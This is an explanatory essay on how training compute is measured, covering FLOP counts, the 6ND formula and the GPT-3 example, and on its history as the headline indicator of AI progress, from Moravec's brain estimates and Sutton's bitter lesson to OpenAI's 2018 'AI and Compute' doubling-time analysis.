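# How training compute became the headline indicator of AI progress

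## What training compute is and how it is counted

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train an AI model. Since 2018, forecasters, AI companies and lawmakers have relied on it more than on any other number to describe how fast AI is advancing. It measures how much calculation went into a model, not how well the model writes, codes or reasons, but it is commonly used as a stand-in for those abilities. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) called compute "a quantifiable proxy for the progress of ML research".

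### Operations and speeds

The unit of training compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation. Computers usually store numbers with a fractional part as floating-point numbers, which consist of a string of digits and an exponent, much as in scientific notation. Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable artificial intelligence systems, by domain* (2025) defines one FLOP as a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of such numbers.

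FLOP/s, operations per second, is a speed. People often confuse it with FLOP, a count of operations, partly because engineers write both as some version of "flops". To estimate how many operations a chip performed, one multiplies its advertised speed by the time it ran, then adjusts downward because chips rarely reach that speed. They spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. *Estimation*, a counting manual from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, applies this method to an image model that OpenAI trained in 2020. OpenAI reported about 2,500 days of chip time on Nvidia's V100. That chip has a top speed of 125 trillion FLOP/s, and Epoch assumes that it achieved 30% of this in practice. With 86,400 seconds in a day, the total is 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

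Some papers use a larger unit, the petaflop/s-day. It is the number of operations a machine performs in one day at 10^15 operations per second, which is 10^15 × 86,400, or 8.64 × 10^19. The unit is a count of operations rather than a speed, just as a kilowatt-hour is an amount of energy rather than power.

Sources count operations slightly differently. Most of a neural network's computation consists of multiplying two numbers and adding the product to a running total, and many chips do both in one instruction. Some measuring software counts that pair as one operation. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* counts it as two, as chip makers do in their speed ratings, so a comparison that mixes the two conventions can be off by a factor of two. Epoch also ignores numerical precision, so an operation on 16-bit numbers counts the same as one on 32-bit numbers.

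### The 6ND formula

A neural network turns an input into an output by means of its parameters, adjustable numbers that set how strongly one value inside the network affects another. A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens that the model processes during training, its training compute C is roughly

C ≈ 6ND

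*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used this estimate, with D as the number of tokens per batch times the number of batches. The 6 is the number of operations per parameter per token. *TESSERA v2* (2026), a paper on models for Earth observation, gives the derivation for a single layer, and the same reasoning holds for a language model.

Training begins with a forward pass, in which the model predicts the next token. Each parameter multiplies one incoming value, and the layer adds the product to a sum, which makes 2 FLOP per parameter. The backward pass then works out how the parameters should change to improve the prediction. At every layer it does two calculations, each of which takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter. The first passes the error signal back to the previous layer, and the second finds how much each parameter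 contributed to the error. The total for each token is therefore 6 FLOP per parameter, 2 in the forward pass and 4 in the backward pass. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million parameters, so it needs about 6 million FLOP per token. Updating the parameters adds very little, because trainers do it only once per batch; for GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI described in 2020, a batch held 3.2 million tokens.

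GPT-3 is the standard worked example. It has 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens:

6 × 175 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP

Dividing by 8.64 × 10^19 gives about 3,650 petaflop/s-days, or ten years on a machine running at one petaflop/s. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, gives slightly lower figures, 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP and 3,640 petaflop/s-days, because it uses a more precise parameter count of 174.6 billion. The 300 billion tokens include repeats. OpenAI went through Wikipedia 3.4 times during training but used less than half of its largest collection of web pages.

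The largest training runs of 2025 probably used more than 10^26 FLOP, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, which summarises an international scientific review. That is over 300 times as much as GPT-3's training used. American lawmakers have also used 10^26 FLOP as a legal threshold.

Because the formula multiplies model size by the amount of training data, models of very different sizes can have nearly the same training compute. A smaller version of GPT-3 with 2.65 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens, while RoBERTa-Large, an earlier language model, has only 355 million parameters but trained on 2 trillion tokens. The formula gives both between 4 and 5 × 10^21 FLOP, although the GPT-3 model ranks far ahead by parameter count and RoBERTa-Large by data.

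The 6ND approximation leaves out part of the attention operation, the step in which a model relates each token to the others in the passage. The compute needed for that part grows with the length of the passage. By Kaplan and colleagues' formula for the forward pass, it would have added between 1 and 2% for GPT-3, which read passages of 2,048 tokens. *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (2024) made a fuller count for the Llama 2 language models and got totals 12% above 6ND for the smallest model and 20% above it for the largest. For mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parameters, Epoch AI counts only those active parameters as N.

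These errors are small compared with the uncertainty that secrecy creates. When a developer publishes neither N nor D, outsiders have to estimate compute from what they can learn about the model's design, or about the chips and time used to train it. Epoch grades its estimates by how uncertain they are. It is 90% confident that its best estimates are within a factor of 3 of the true value, in either direction. For the next grade the factor is 10, and for the most speculative it is 31. Epoch's estimate for GPT-4 is in the most speculative grade.

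### What the count leaves out

When people quote a model's training compute, they normally mean the compute used in the final training run, the one that produced the released model. The usual figure excludes the work done before that run, such as testing ideas at small scale, generating artificial training data, restarting crashed jobs, and training whole models that are never released. Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022) explains in a footnote that this is because researchers seldom report anything except the final run, so outsiders can't add up the rest.

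Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that final runs made up 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on R&D compute in 2024, 12.3% of Z.ai's and 22.6% of MiniMax's. Z.ai and MiniMax are smaller Chinese companies that had disclosed their spending before going public. Final runs probably account for a somewhat larger share of FLOP than of spending, because experiments tend to leave chips idle for longer than a big production run does, so a dollar spent on them buys fewer operations. The estimates also have wide error bars, especially for MiniMax, where a single family of video models makes up a large part of the estimate.

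A training compute figure describes a model. It is a poor guide to how much computing power a company needed to learn how to build that model, or to how much the company has.

### From doubling times to yearly growth

Writers on compute usually describe growth by a doubling time, the time an exponentially growing quantity takes to double. A quantity that doubles every T months grows by a factor of 2^(12/T) in a year. Three doubling times recur in the literature: the 3.4 months that OpenAI reported for 2012 to 2018, and the roughly 20 months before about 2010 and roughly 6 months after it that Sevilla and colleagues found.

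| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in five years |
|---|---|---|
| 3.4 months | about 11.5-fold | about 205,000-fold |
| 6 months | 4-fold | 1,024-fold |
| 20 months | about 1.5-fold | 8-fold |

From the same starting point, compute that doubles every 3.4 months will be 200 times as large after five years as compute that doubles every 6 months. Compute that grows by a factor of g in a year doubles every 12 × log 2 / log g months, so tenfold yearly growth means a doubling every 3.6 months. Some papers instead report growth in orders of magnitude (factors of ten) per year, so fourfold yearly growth is written as about 0.6.

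### Pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference

Developers use compute on a language model in three main ways. The first is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict each next token in a very large amount of text. 6ND describes this process most directly.

Reinforcement learning follows pretraining. The model attempts tasks, and the training process adjusts its parameters according to a reward, for example for a correct answer to a mathematics problem. Jared Kaplan, now chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, describes this second stage in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) as the one in which models learn to solve science problems, write code and act as helpful assistants. The operation count differs from pretraining because the model has to produce its own training material. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*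 (2026) counts one forward pass to write an answer, another for a reference copy of the model to evaluate it, and then the usual operations for training on it. A forward pass takes 2N operations per token and training takes 6N, so each token of an answer takes about 10N, compared with 6N for a token in pretraining.

Published totals differ in how they count compute used after pretraining. Denain and Wu include all of it in the final run, whereas Epoch's database has a separate column for later fine-tuning. Two figures for the same model can therefore differ without either being wrong.

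Inference is the use of the finished model. It needs only forward passes, so each token takes about 2N FLOP, or 350 billion for GPT-3. At that rate GPT-3 would have to process 900 billion tokens, three times as many as it trained on, before inference had used as much compute as training. A popular model can exceed such a threshold, and inference compute also rises when a model writes out long reasoning before it answers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $1.8 billion on inference in 2024, compared with about $5 billion on computing for research and development. Training compute excludes the inference that users pay for, however much a model's performance may depend on it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) attributes an increasing part of recent improvement to training after the pretraining stage and to extra computation at the time of use.

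### Measures of input and measures of output

Compute, money and data are inputs. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, the 2018 analysis that most people cite as "AI and Compute", named better algorithms, data and compute as three drivers of AI progress. It presented compute as a measure of only one of them, chosen because the other two are difficult to track.

Outputs are what a model achieves, and one common measure of them is a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks with a score. OpenAI tested GPT-3 on several, including LAMBADA, in which the model must predict the last word of a passage and needs the context of the whole passage to do so. With the same training compute of 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP, GPT-3 got 76% of the words right when it saw the passage alone, and 86% when the researchers recast the task as filling in a blank and showed it some solved examples first.

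The other measure is loss, or how badly a model predicts text. It is the average, over many tokens, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and one that always gave it one twentieth would have a loss of 3.0. Researchers often report perplexity instead, which is e raised to the power of the loss and is easier to interpret. GPT-3 had a perplexity of 20.5 on a traditional test set of English text, which is about the uncertainty of choosing among 20 equally likely words. The best earlier result by a model without special training for that test was 35.8.

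Loss is an output, but only of pretraining. As Kaplan points out, pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that comes afterwards, so a company can make a model much better at mathematics or programming in that second stage without changing its pretraining loss.

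## The argument from computing power, from Moravec to the bitter lesson (1976–2019)

Decades before anyone tracked training compute, a few AI researchers argued that slow computers were holding their field back. In May 1976, Hans Moravec, a roboticist then at Stanford University, estimated in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* that the computers in AI laboratories were about a million times too slow to match a human brain. He thought his colleagues were wasting effort on clever shortcuts that might not exist, and compared them with early aircraft designers. A designer with a weak engine has to get everything else almost perfect to get off the ground, but "with enough power anything will fly", and the wings can be improved later.

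### A million times too slow

Moravec reached the figure of a million in two ways. One started from vision. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, and the eye handles about ten images a second. Moravec judged the visual cortex thick enough for about a thousand layers of neurons, each applying one simple operation, such as finding edges, to the whole image. That makes 10,000 whole-image operations a second. The PDP-10, the usual computer in AI laboratories, needed 160 seconds for one such operation on a million-point image, so matching human vision would take 1.6 million PDP-10s. Moravec then cut this estimate to about 100,000, because a computer does not need to apply every operation to every part of a picture.

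Moravec's other estimate covered the whole brain. He assumed 40 billion neurons, each able to switch between firing and not firing a thousand times a second, which gives 4 × 10^13 bits per second. By the same measure, a PDP-10 processed at most about 10^7 bits per second. He described the gap as a factor of roughly a million.

Moravec then looked at prices. In 1976, $1,000 bought a machine slightly weaker than a PDP-10, so $1 million bought a thousand of them. The price of computing power had been falling tenfold every five years. He expected cheap microprocessors to make it fall a hundredfold in the next five years and then tenfold again in the five after that. By about 1986, $1 million would buy computing power equivalent to a human brain's.

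John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, replied within weeks in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976). He saw no guarantee that the ideas of the time would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the computing power. He also proposed a test, based on the fact that a slow computer can do whatever a fast one can if it has enough time. By Moravec's figures, a PDP-10 should be able to process one picture fully in 160,000 seconds, or just under two days. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time, so if brute force could solve vision, he should have been able to demonstrate it.

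This is a good objection to the idea that AI lacked only computing power. It is weaker against another argument in Moravec's essay, that faster machines would let researchers test many rival schemes and learn from the results. Hardly anyone can work by trial and error when each picture takes two days. McCarthy also conceded that the shortest path to AI might include the millionfold increase in computing power.

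### From the retina to the 2020s

Moravec returned to the question in an article that became the best-known version of the argument. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, started from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because researchers understood its function well and had written robot vision programs that did something similar. His calculation has four steps:

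1. The retina detects edges or motion at about a million points in the image, ten times a second.
2. A robot vision program needs about 100 computer instructions for each detection.
3. Matching the retina therefore takes 1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 1 billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second).
4. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the brain takes about 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second.

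Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer needed about 16,000 instructions per position, so it would have had to run at about 3 million MIPS to match Deep Blue at chess. That is one thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain, and he found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But he had no separate measurement of that fraction, and a tenth or a hundredth would have sounded just as plausible, so the check adds little support to his estimate.

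Moravec again based his date on prices. The computing power a given sum could buy had doubled every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and about every 12 months by the late 1990s. He argued that humanlike machines would make economic sense only when their "brains" cost about $1,000, and he expected computers at that price to reach 100 million MIPS in the 2020s.

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, made the same kind of forecast with a larger estimate of the brain's computing power. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, an appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*, puts it at 10^16 calculations per second and predicts that $1,000 would buy that much around 2023.

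| Forecast | Speed needed to match the brain, per second | Price of the machine | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1976 | about 10^12 instructions (a million PDP-10s) | $1 million | about 1986 |
| Moravec, 1998 | about 10^14 instructions | $1,000 | 2020s |
| Kurzweil | about 10^16 calculations | $1,000 | about 2023 |

Moravec's 1998 estimate of the computing power needed to match the human brain was a hundred times his 1976 estimate. By the earlier estimate, the biggest supercomputers of 1998, at a few million MIPS, had already overtaken the brain.

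Other researchers disagreed about the 1998 figure too. Anders Sandberg, who commented on Moravec's article for the journal that published it, pointed out that the brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina, so scaling by neuron count instead of volume would give 1 million to 10 million MIPS. Sandberg himself roughly estimated 10 billion MIPS, based on the number of signals passing between small columns of cells in the cortex. Moravec preferred volume because two small neurons could evolve as easily as one large one.

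These estimates differ by a factor of up to 10,000, but if computing power per dollar doubles every year, that difference shifts the forecast date by only 13 years. Exponential growth therefore makes the forecast look fairly precise even though the estimate of the brain's computing power is very uncertain.

The price forecast held up well for at least its first two decades. Grace (2015) found that buying a billion FLOP/s cost about $3, while Moravec's curve implied about $1. By the conversion Grace used, 100 million MIPS is about 4 × 10^13 FLOP/s. One Nvidia V100 reaches about that speed at 30% of its maximum, though it cost far more than $1,000.

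Moravec's figure, however, is the speed needed to run an intelligent machine, not the compute needed to train one. He did foresee the difference. He wrote that factories might train robot software on computers a thousand times as powerful as the ones inside the robots, then copy the result into each machine. But he didn't estimate how much compute this training would take. Later forecasters tried to estimate it, also by starting from the brain.

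### The assumption about software

We can use the date when hardware will match the brain to predict when machines will match people only if someone has written adequate programs by then. The argument therefore also depends on good enough algorithms appearing soon after the hardware becomes cheap.

Moravec's evidence was historical. From 1960 to 1990, he wrote, computers became a hundred thousand times more powerful, but the typical AI program still ran at about 1 MIPS because budgets fell as fast as prices, and progress was poor. After 1990 the power available to each program doubled every year, and machines began to read text, recognise speech and drive across country. Chess programs had improved throughout, which supported his argument because computer companies had always lent chess programmers their biggest machines.

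Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, objected that Moravec's examples of chess, image analysis, and speech and handwriting recognition were unrepresentative. Many AI researchers had avoided these fields because they thought computing power was the bottleneck, and worked instead on problems where they believed the limit was how much a program knew. If they were right, there was no reason to expect progress on those problems to follow the speed of computers.

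Under questioning, Moravec said he assumed that engineers could reach AI through a feasible amount of trial and error, since evolution had produced intelligence in no more than about 10^18 "survival experiments", including the failures. He also sketched a model in which a thousand researchers with ordinary workstations reach human-level AI in year 20, when their machines are fast enough. If their funders dismiss all but ten and spend the savings on supercomputers, the hardware is ready in year 14. But Moravec doubted that ten people could make enough attempts by then, because many discoveries depend on luck. So even in his own model, computing power set the pace only as long as enough people were working. Hanson replied that the model still lacked a formula for how the rate of successful trials depends on computing power and the number of researchers.

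Kurzweil expected the software to come from studying the brain, because scanners were improving exponentially and models of the brain would follow. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, he combined the hardware and software forecasts to predict that by the end of the 2020s computers would pass the Turing test, in which a machine has to be indistinguishable from a person in conversation. He acknowledged in Edge's *The Singularity* that the software forecast was the more controversial.

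### Sutton's bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, restated the case for computing power in March 2019, the year after OpenAI published its trend in training compute. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), an essay of only about a thousand words, argues from the history of AI research rather than from an estimate of the brain's computing power. It concludes that general methods that make use of computation work best in the end, "and by a large margin".

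Sutton's explanation begins with the exponentially falling cost of computation. A researcher's computing power hardly changes during a single project, so the obvious way to improve a program is to build in what people know about the task. This works and is satisfying. But over a slightly longer period, far more computation becomes available, and programs full of human knowledge are often badly suited to using it. Their progress levels off, and a simpler method that can use the extra computation overtakes them. Sutton called the lesson bitter because this annoys the people who built the earlier programs.

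Sutton gave four cases. In chess, most researchers had tried to capture human understanding of the game, and were dismayed when Deep Blue won in 1997 by searching through enormous numbers of moves. The same pattern appeared in Go 20 years later. Researchers first worked hard to avoid search, and succeeded only when they combined large-scale search with self-play, in which a program learns to judge positions by playing against itself.

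Speech recognition followed the same pattern in the 1970s, when DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, sponsored a competition. Some entrants built in knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. Others used hidden Markov models, a statistical method that needed much more computation, and the statistical entrants won. Deep learning later relied even more on computation and less on built-in knowledge. In computer vision, researchers once programmed machines to look for edges, simple solid shapes or hand-designed image features. Modern neural networks use almost none of this and perform much better.

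From these cases Sutton concluded that two kinds of method, search (working through possible actions and their consequences) and learning, seem to keep improving however much computation they receive. He advised researchers to build into AI systems only general methods for discovering things, not what people have already discovered.

Moravec had to assume that somebody would invent the right software in time. Sutton's examples fill part of this gap, because the winning method was often an old and rather simple one that became good when computers became fast. In the 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, Patel asked Sutton how new the techniques were behind AlphaGo, the program that brought AI to superhuman level in Go. Sutton said AlphaGo was in some sense a scaled-up TD-Gammon, a much earlier backgammon program, but that its search was new.

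### From winning methods to a measure of capability

In "The Bitter Lesson", Sutton compared methods over decades. People often cite the essay as a reason to treat training compute as a measure of AI progress. But when they use compute this way, they compare models, or the state of the field at two dates, and infer that more compute means more capability. Sutton's claim supports that inference only if several other assumptions hold.

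For training compute to indicate AI progress, developers have to use the computation that falling prices make available. Sutton wrote about the cost of an operation, but a model's training compute also depends on how much money a company decides to spend. Methods have to stay the same or improve at a known rate, because otherwise two models with equal compute can differ widely in ability. There also has to be enough data and a stable relation between compute and performance, so that a tenfold increase in compute predicts a particular change in performance. Sutton's essay contains no such relation. Researchers began to supply one in 2020 with scaling laws, though for loss rather than for capability in general.

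Sutton also wrote that building in human knowledge "always helps in the short term", which counts against using compute as an indicator of progress over short periods. If so, a system with less compute and more built-in knowledge may well be the better one at any given moment. The lesson gives some reason to expect a compute trend to follow capability over several decades, but much less reason to rank two models released in the same year by their FLOP.

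### Brooks, Welling and Nielsen

Within a week, the roboticist Rodney Brooks published a rebuttal, *A Better Lesson*, arguing that Sutton had overlooked how much human design remained in the successes of deep learning. In Brooks's view, researchers had moved the human ingenuity to another place and stopped counting it. The standard network for labelling images, the convolutional network, applies the same small pattern detectors at every position. People designed it that way because an object can appear anywhere in the frame. A network that had to learn this for itself would need many orders of magnitude more computation. People also choose the rest of the architecture, plan the training and label the examples.

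Sutton can answer that he never claimed human design would disappear. His essay mentions convolution as one of the few ideas that vision networks still contain. Unlike a rule about stop signs, an assumption that holds for every image also keeps helping as networks grow. I think the lesson about methods therefore still holds, but Brooks's point matters for compute as an indicator. Designing better architectures and training procedures improves models, and a count of operations leaves that work out.

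Brooks also objected to the cost. Only very large companies could afford the biggest training runs, and chips were no longer improving as they had. He reported that some computer architects thought the doubling time for computation on a single chip was stretching from one year to twenty. The physicist Michael Nielsen, in notes on Sutton's essay, agreed that progress would slow but guessed that computation per dollar might still improve a millionfold over the next few decades, through specialised chips and circuits stacked in three dimensions. He also expected more organisations to pay millions of dollars to train a network. Higher spending did keep training compute growing, but such growth lasts only while budgets keep rising, and Sutton's argument depended on computation getting cheaper.

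Max Welling, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, thought that Sutton had neglected data. Clark (2019) reported in *Import AI 143* that Welling based his reply on the bias-variance tradeoff. A model with few built-in assumptions can fit almost any pattern, so when examples are scarce it also fits accidents in them and then fails on new cases. Built-in assumptions prevent some of these errors, but they can also be wrong. A model can do without them when it has plenty of data, but otherwise human knowledge has to fill the gaps. For example, Welling thought that more computation would not solve most of the problems in self-driving cars, and that models would need some built-in knowledge of physics.

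The best reply is that computation can sometimes produce data. A Go program that plays against itself can generate as many games as it has time for, and the rules determine who won each one. This works less well for driving, because nobody has a complete set of rules to simulate. It may not work well for language either. Rogers (2026), in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, argued that the comparison with games fails for language because much of what a language model has to learn is human knowledge. Generated text can teach a model the format of a summary, for example, but the facts have to come from people.

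The 6ND formula includes the number of tokens, but not whether the text is new or repeated, useful or useless. Welling's objection to the bitter lesson therefore also applies to training compute as an indicator.

Nielsen questioned Sutton's reading of the chess case because he regarded Deep Blue as a hybrid of search and expertise. It searched on a massive scale, but it also evaluated positions using roughly 8,000 features, many based on expert knowledge. One feature, concerning the value of a rook behind a pawn that might soon capture another pawn, was critical in the second game of the 1997 match. AlphaZero, a later program, learned chess from the rules alone and surpassed human players, which fits Sutton's account. Nielsen guessed, without claiming evidence, that the same approach running on 1997 computers would have lost badly to Deep Blue.

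Nielsen also complained that Sutton's word "ultimately" could mean five years or a hundred. That vagueness is a bigger problem for forecasters, who need dates, than for Sutton, who was describing the long run and could point out that AlphaZero did eventually arrive. Nielsen's other counterexample was the factoring of large whole numbers, where better algorithms devised by people have contributed far more than faster chips, so someone who tracked only computing power would have missed most of the progress.

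### Sutton on large language models

By 2025, many AI researchers were citing the bitter lesson in support of ever larger language models. Sutton himself was not convinced. When Patel asked whether these models were an example of the lesson, Sutton said they were clearly a way of using massive computation, at least until they ran out of internet text, but also a way of putting in a great deal of human knowledge, which the lesson warns against. He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which he said would be another instance of the bitter lesson.

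He mainly objected that a language model learns what a person would say rather than what will happen in the world. It has no goal outside the text, so it has no basis for judging whether an action was good, and it does not keep learning while people use it. Patel replied that a language model could serve as the starting point, because learning from human text lets it get some answers right, and reinforcement learning can then improve it through experience. He pointed to models that had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton answered that mathematics is a special case, closer to planning than to learning about the physical world. He granted that starting from human knowledge was not a mistake in principle, but said that in practice it had always turned out badly because researchers became locked into it.

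Patel still disagreed afterwards, and in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (2025) he described imitation and reinforcement learning as complementary. Developers have largely followed that approach, using reinforcement learning after pretraining. The Tech, a student newspaper at MIT, reported in May 2026 that Sutton still regarded large language models as a "dead end" for superintelligence. He has since co-founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continually from experience, according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*.

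The disagreement affects how to read a chart of training compute. If Patel is right, the operations used to train language models contribute to progress toward more general systems. If Sutton is right, much of the growth on that chart comes from a method that will level off, and the systems that replace it may start with less training compute. When Patel asked whether the bitter lesson would still hold once AI systems were doing the research, Sutton called it an empirical observation about 70 years of history, which need not apply to the next 70.

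## OpenAI's "AI and Compute" and the 3.4-month doubling time (2018–2019)

Sutton argued from the falling price of computation but did not measure how much of it AI systems had used. Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, researchers at OpenAI, had measured this ten months earlier. In OpenAI's *AI and compute*, published on 16 May 2018, they reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012 and had grown more than 300,000-fold. They compared this with Moore's law, the observation that the computing power of a single chip doubles about every two years, which would have produced only 7-fold growth.

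### Fifteen systems

The growth rate comes from a line fitted to 15 systems. The earliest is AlexNet, a neural network that beat older image-recognition programs by a wide margin in 2012. The latest are AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, game-playing programs that DeepMind, Google's sister company, trained through self-play. The systems in between include more image-recognition networks, translation and speech systems, a program called DQN that learned Atari games, and OpenAI's own bot for the video game Dota 2. To be included, a result had to be fairly well known, use a lot of compute for its time, and have enough published detail to estimate that compute.

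Those criteria left room for judgement. The chart included DQN, which OpenAI estimated had used 0.000027 petaflop/s-days, about a two-hundredth of what AlexNet had used and not much compute for its time. The journalist Dave Gershgorn thought this outlier was the most interesting thing on the chart, according to Synced's *AI Doubling Its Compute Every 3.5 Months*, a collection of reactions from the following day.

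OpenAI's two headline numbers, a 300,000-fold increase and a 3.4-month doubling time, are consistent. The increase is about 18.2 doublings, which would take 62 months at that rate. AlexNet dates from September 2012 and AlphaGo Zero from October 2017, 61 months later. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, put AlphaGo Zero at 1,860 petaflop/s-days. Dividing that by OpenAI's two estimates for AlexNet, 0.0054 and 0.0058 petaflop/s-days, gives increases of about 340,000-fold and 320,000-fold.

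OpenAI first announced a doubling time of 3.5 months. AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018) preserves the original wording and a chart caption giving the fitted line a doubling time of 3.43 months, so the change to 3.4 only corrected the rounding. OpenAI also changed its comparison with Moore's law, which had originally assumed an 18-month doubling time and would have produced 12-fold growth instead of 7-fold. Both the original and revised figures stayed in circulation.

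### Two ways to estimate a training run

Amodei and Hernandez preferred to count operations from a network's design. For AlexNet, OpenAI multiplied five numbers:

1.2 million images × 90 passes through the images × 0.75 billion multiply-and-add pairs × 2 × 3

The 2 × 3 is the same factor of 6 in the 6ND formula. With these rounded inputs, the product is 4.9 × 10^17 FLOP, compared with OpenAI's figure of 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP, or 0.0054 petaflop/s-days.

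When a paper did not describe the network fully enough, they worked from chip time. AlexNet's developers had reported training on two GPUs for five to six days. A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is a chip designed for video games that does many calculations in parallel, which also suits neural networks. These GPUs had a top speed of 1.58 × 10^-3 petaflop/s:

2 GPUs × 1.58 × 10^-3 petaflop/s × 5.5 days × 0.33 ≈ 0.0058 petaflop/s-days

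The 0.33 is an assumption that the chips ran at a third of their top speed. Amodei and Hernandez based it on their own experience and replaced it when they knew more about a run. They used the first method for most of the systems, and both methods whenever they could. In most cases they also checked with the researchers who had built the system.

| System | Counting operations (petaflop/s-days) | GPU time (petaflop/s-days) |
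|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (images) | 0.0054 | 0.0058 |
| Seq2Seq (translation) | 0.085 | 0.093 |
| VGG (images) | 0.098 | 0.12 |
| DeepSpeech2 (speech) | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Neural Architecture Search (network design) | 22 | 31 |

The two methods never differ by more than about 40% here. Other estimates were rougher. The published training run of Google's neural translation system used about 2.4 petaflop/s-days, but the version Google put into service was trained on 100 to 1,000 times as much data, in one pass instead of ten, so it needed 10 to 100 times as much compute. Amodei and Hernandez used a value in the middle of that range, about 32, to get 79 petaflop/s-days.

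OpenAI aimed to estimate each system's compute to within a factor of 2 to 3. Errors of that size hardly affect the trend. If AlexNet really used three times as much compute as OpenAI estimated and AlphaGo Zero only a third as much, compute grew 33,000-fold between the two and doubled every 4.1 months. With the opposite errors, the doubling time is 2.9 months. The choice of systems is a bigger worry. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models*, for example, excludes AlphaGo Zero from its trend as an outlier.

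### Why they measured compute per model

Amodei and Hernandez chose to measure compute rather than algorithms or data because it is "unusually quantifiable". They used the compute needed to train one model, rather than the speed of a single GPU or the capacity of the biggest data centre, because they thought it was the most likely to correlate with how powerful the best models are.

"AI and Compute" measured the total compute used to train each model, rather than the size of data centres, because a company cannot always use all its chips on one model. Developers usually divide training among chips by giving each one different examples and then combining the results. Beyond a certain number of chips, adding more brings less and less benefit. A far larger data centre may therefore not make it possible to train a much better model, while total compute per model already reflects how many chips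 its developers managed to use.

This is a good argument for compute per model over the other two hardware measures, but it doesn't establish how closely compute follows capability. Amodei and Hernandez wrote that more compute seemed to improve performance predictably within many fields, but their charts show only compute and dates. In a later interview, Koehler, Wiblin and Harris's *Danny Hernandez on forecasting and the drivers of AI progress* (2020), Hernandez said the work had shown that compute was worth some attention and "very measurable", but had not settled whether it mattered more than the other factors. He called AI progress one of the fuzziest things he had ever tried to measure, unlike a company's profits, for which accountants have figures for exactly what the owners care about.

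Hernandez did think measuring compute was useful for working out why a new model beats an old one. The new model's developers may have found a better algorithm, collected more data or trained it for longer on more chips. Researchers who know how much compute each model used can begin to tell these explanations apart.

In Synced's collection, the machine learning researcher Jeremy Howard argued that OpenAI had it backwards. People in technology love bigger toys and use whatever they can get, he said, so the chart showed only that researchers had access to more hardware. But Hernandez told Koehler and colleagues that developers kept scaling up as long as the improvement seemed worth the cost. If so, rising compute is some evidence that compute was useful, but weak evidence of how useful, because a company may spend heavily on a small improvement or on one it only hopes for.

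### Results that needed little compute

Amodei and Hernandez acknowledged that massive compute sometimes only exposes the weaknesses of current algorithms. They also listed six important recent results that had needed little of it:

- The transformer, a network design based on attention (June 2017): 0.089 petaflop/s-days.
- An earlier translation model that learned which words of the original to attend to (September 2014): 0.018.
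- Generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images and another tries to spot the fakes (June 2014): less than 0.006.
- Adam, a widely used method for adjusting a network's parameters (December 2014): less than 0.0007.
- Word2vec, which represents words as lists of numbers (October 2013): less than 0.00045.
- Variational autoencoders, another kind of network that generates images (December 2013): less than 0.0000055.

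OpenAI considered the list interesting but not relevant to its measurements, which is fair, since it was measuring the largest runs. But the list matters a good deal if compute is to stand for progress. AlphaGo Zero, which appeared four months after the transformer, used about 21,000 times as much compute, yet the transformer became the basis of GPT-3 and the large language models that followed. Someone ranking the results of 2017 by training compute would have placed the transformer far down. OpenAI did use enormous amounts of compute once it had a good design, but no one could have predicted from the compute trend which design that would be.

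### More chips, for longer

OpenAI divided the years to 2017 into four periods. Before 2012, researchers seldom used GPUs for machine learning, so the results on the chart would have been hard to achieve. From 2012 to 2014, most used one to eight GPUs because few laboratories had the equipment to train on more, and a run took at most about 0.1 petaflop/s-days. From 2014 to 2016, the large runs used 10 to 100 faster GPUs and reached 10 petaflop/s-days, but limits on dividing training examples among GPUs made even larger runs hardly worthwhile.

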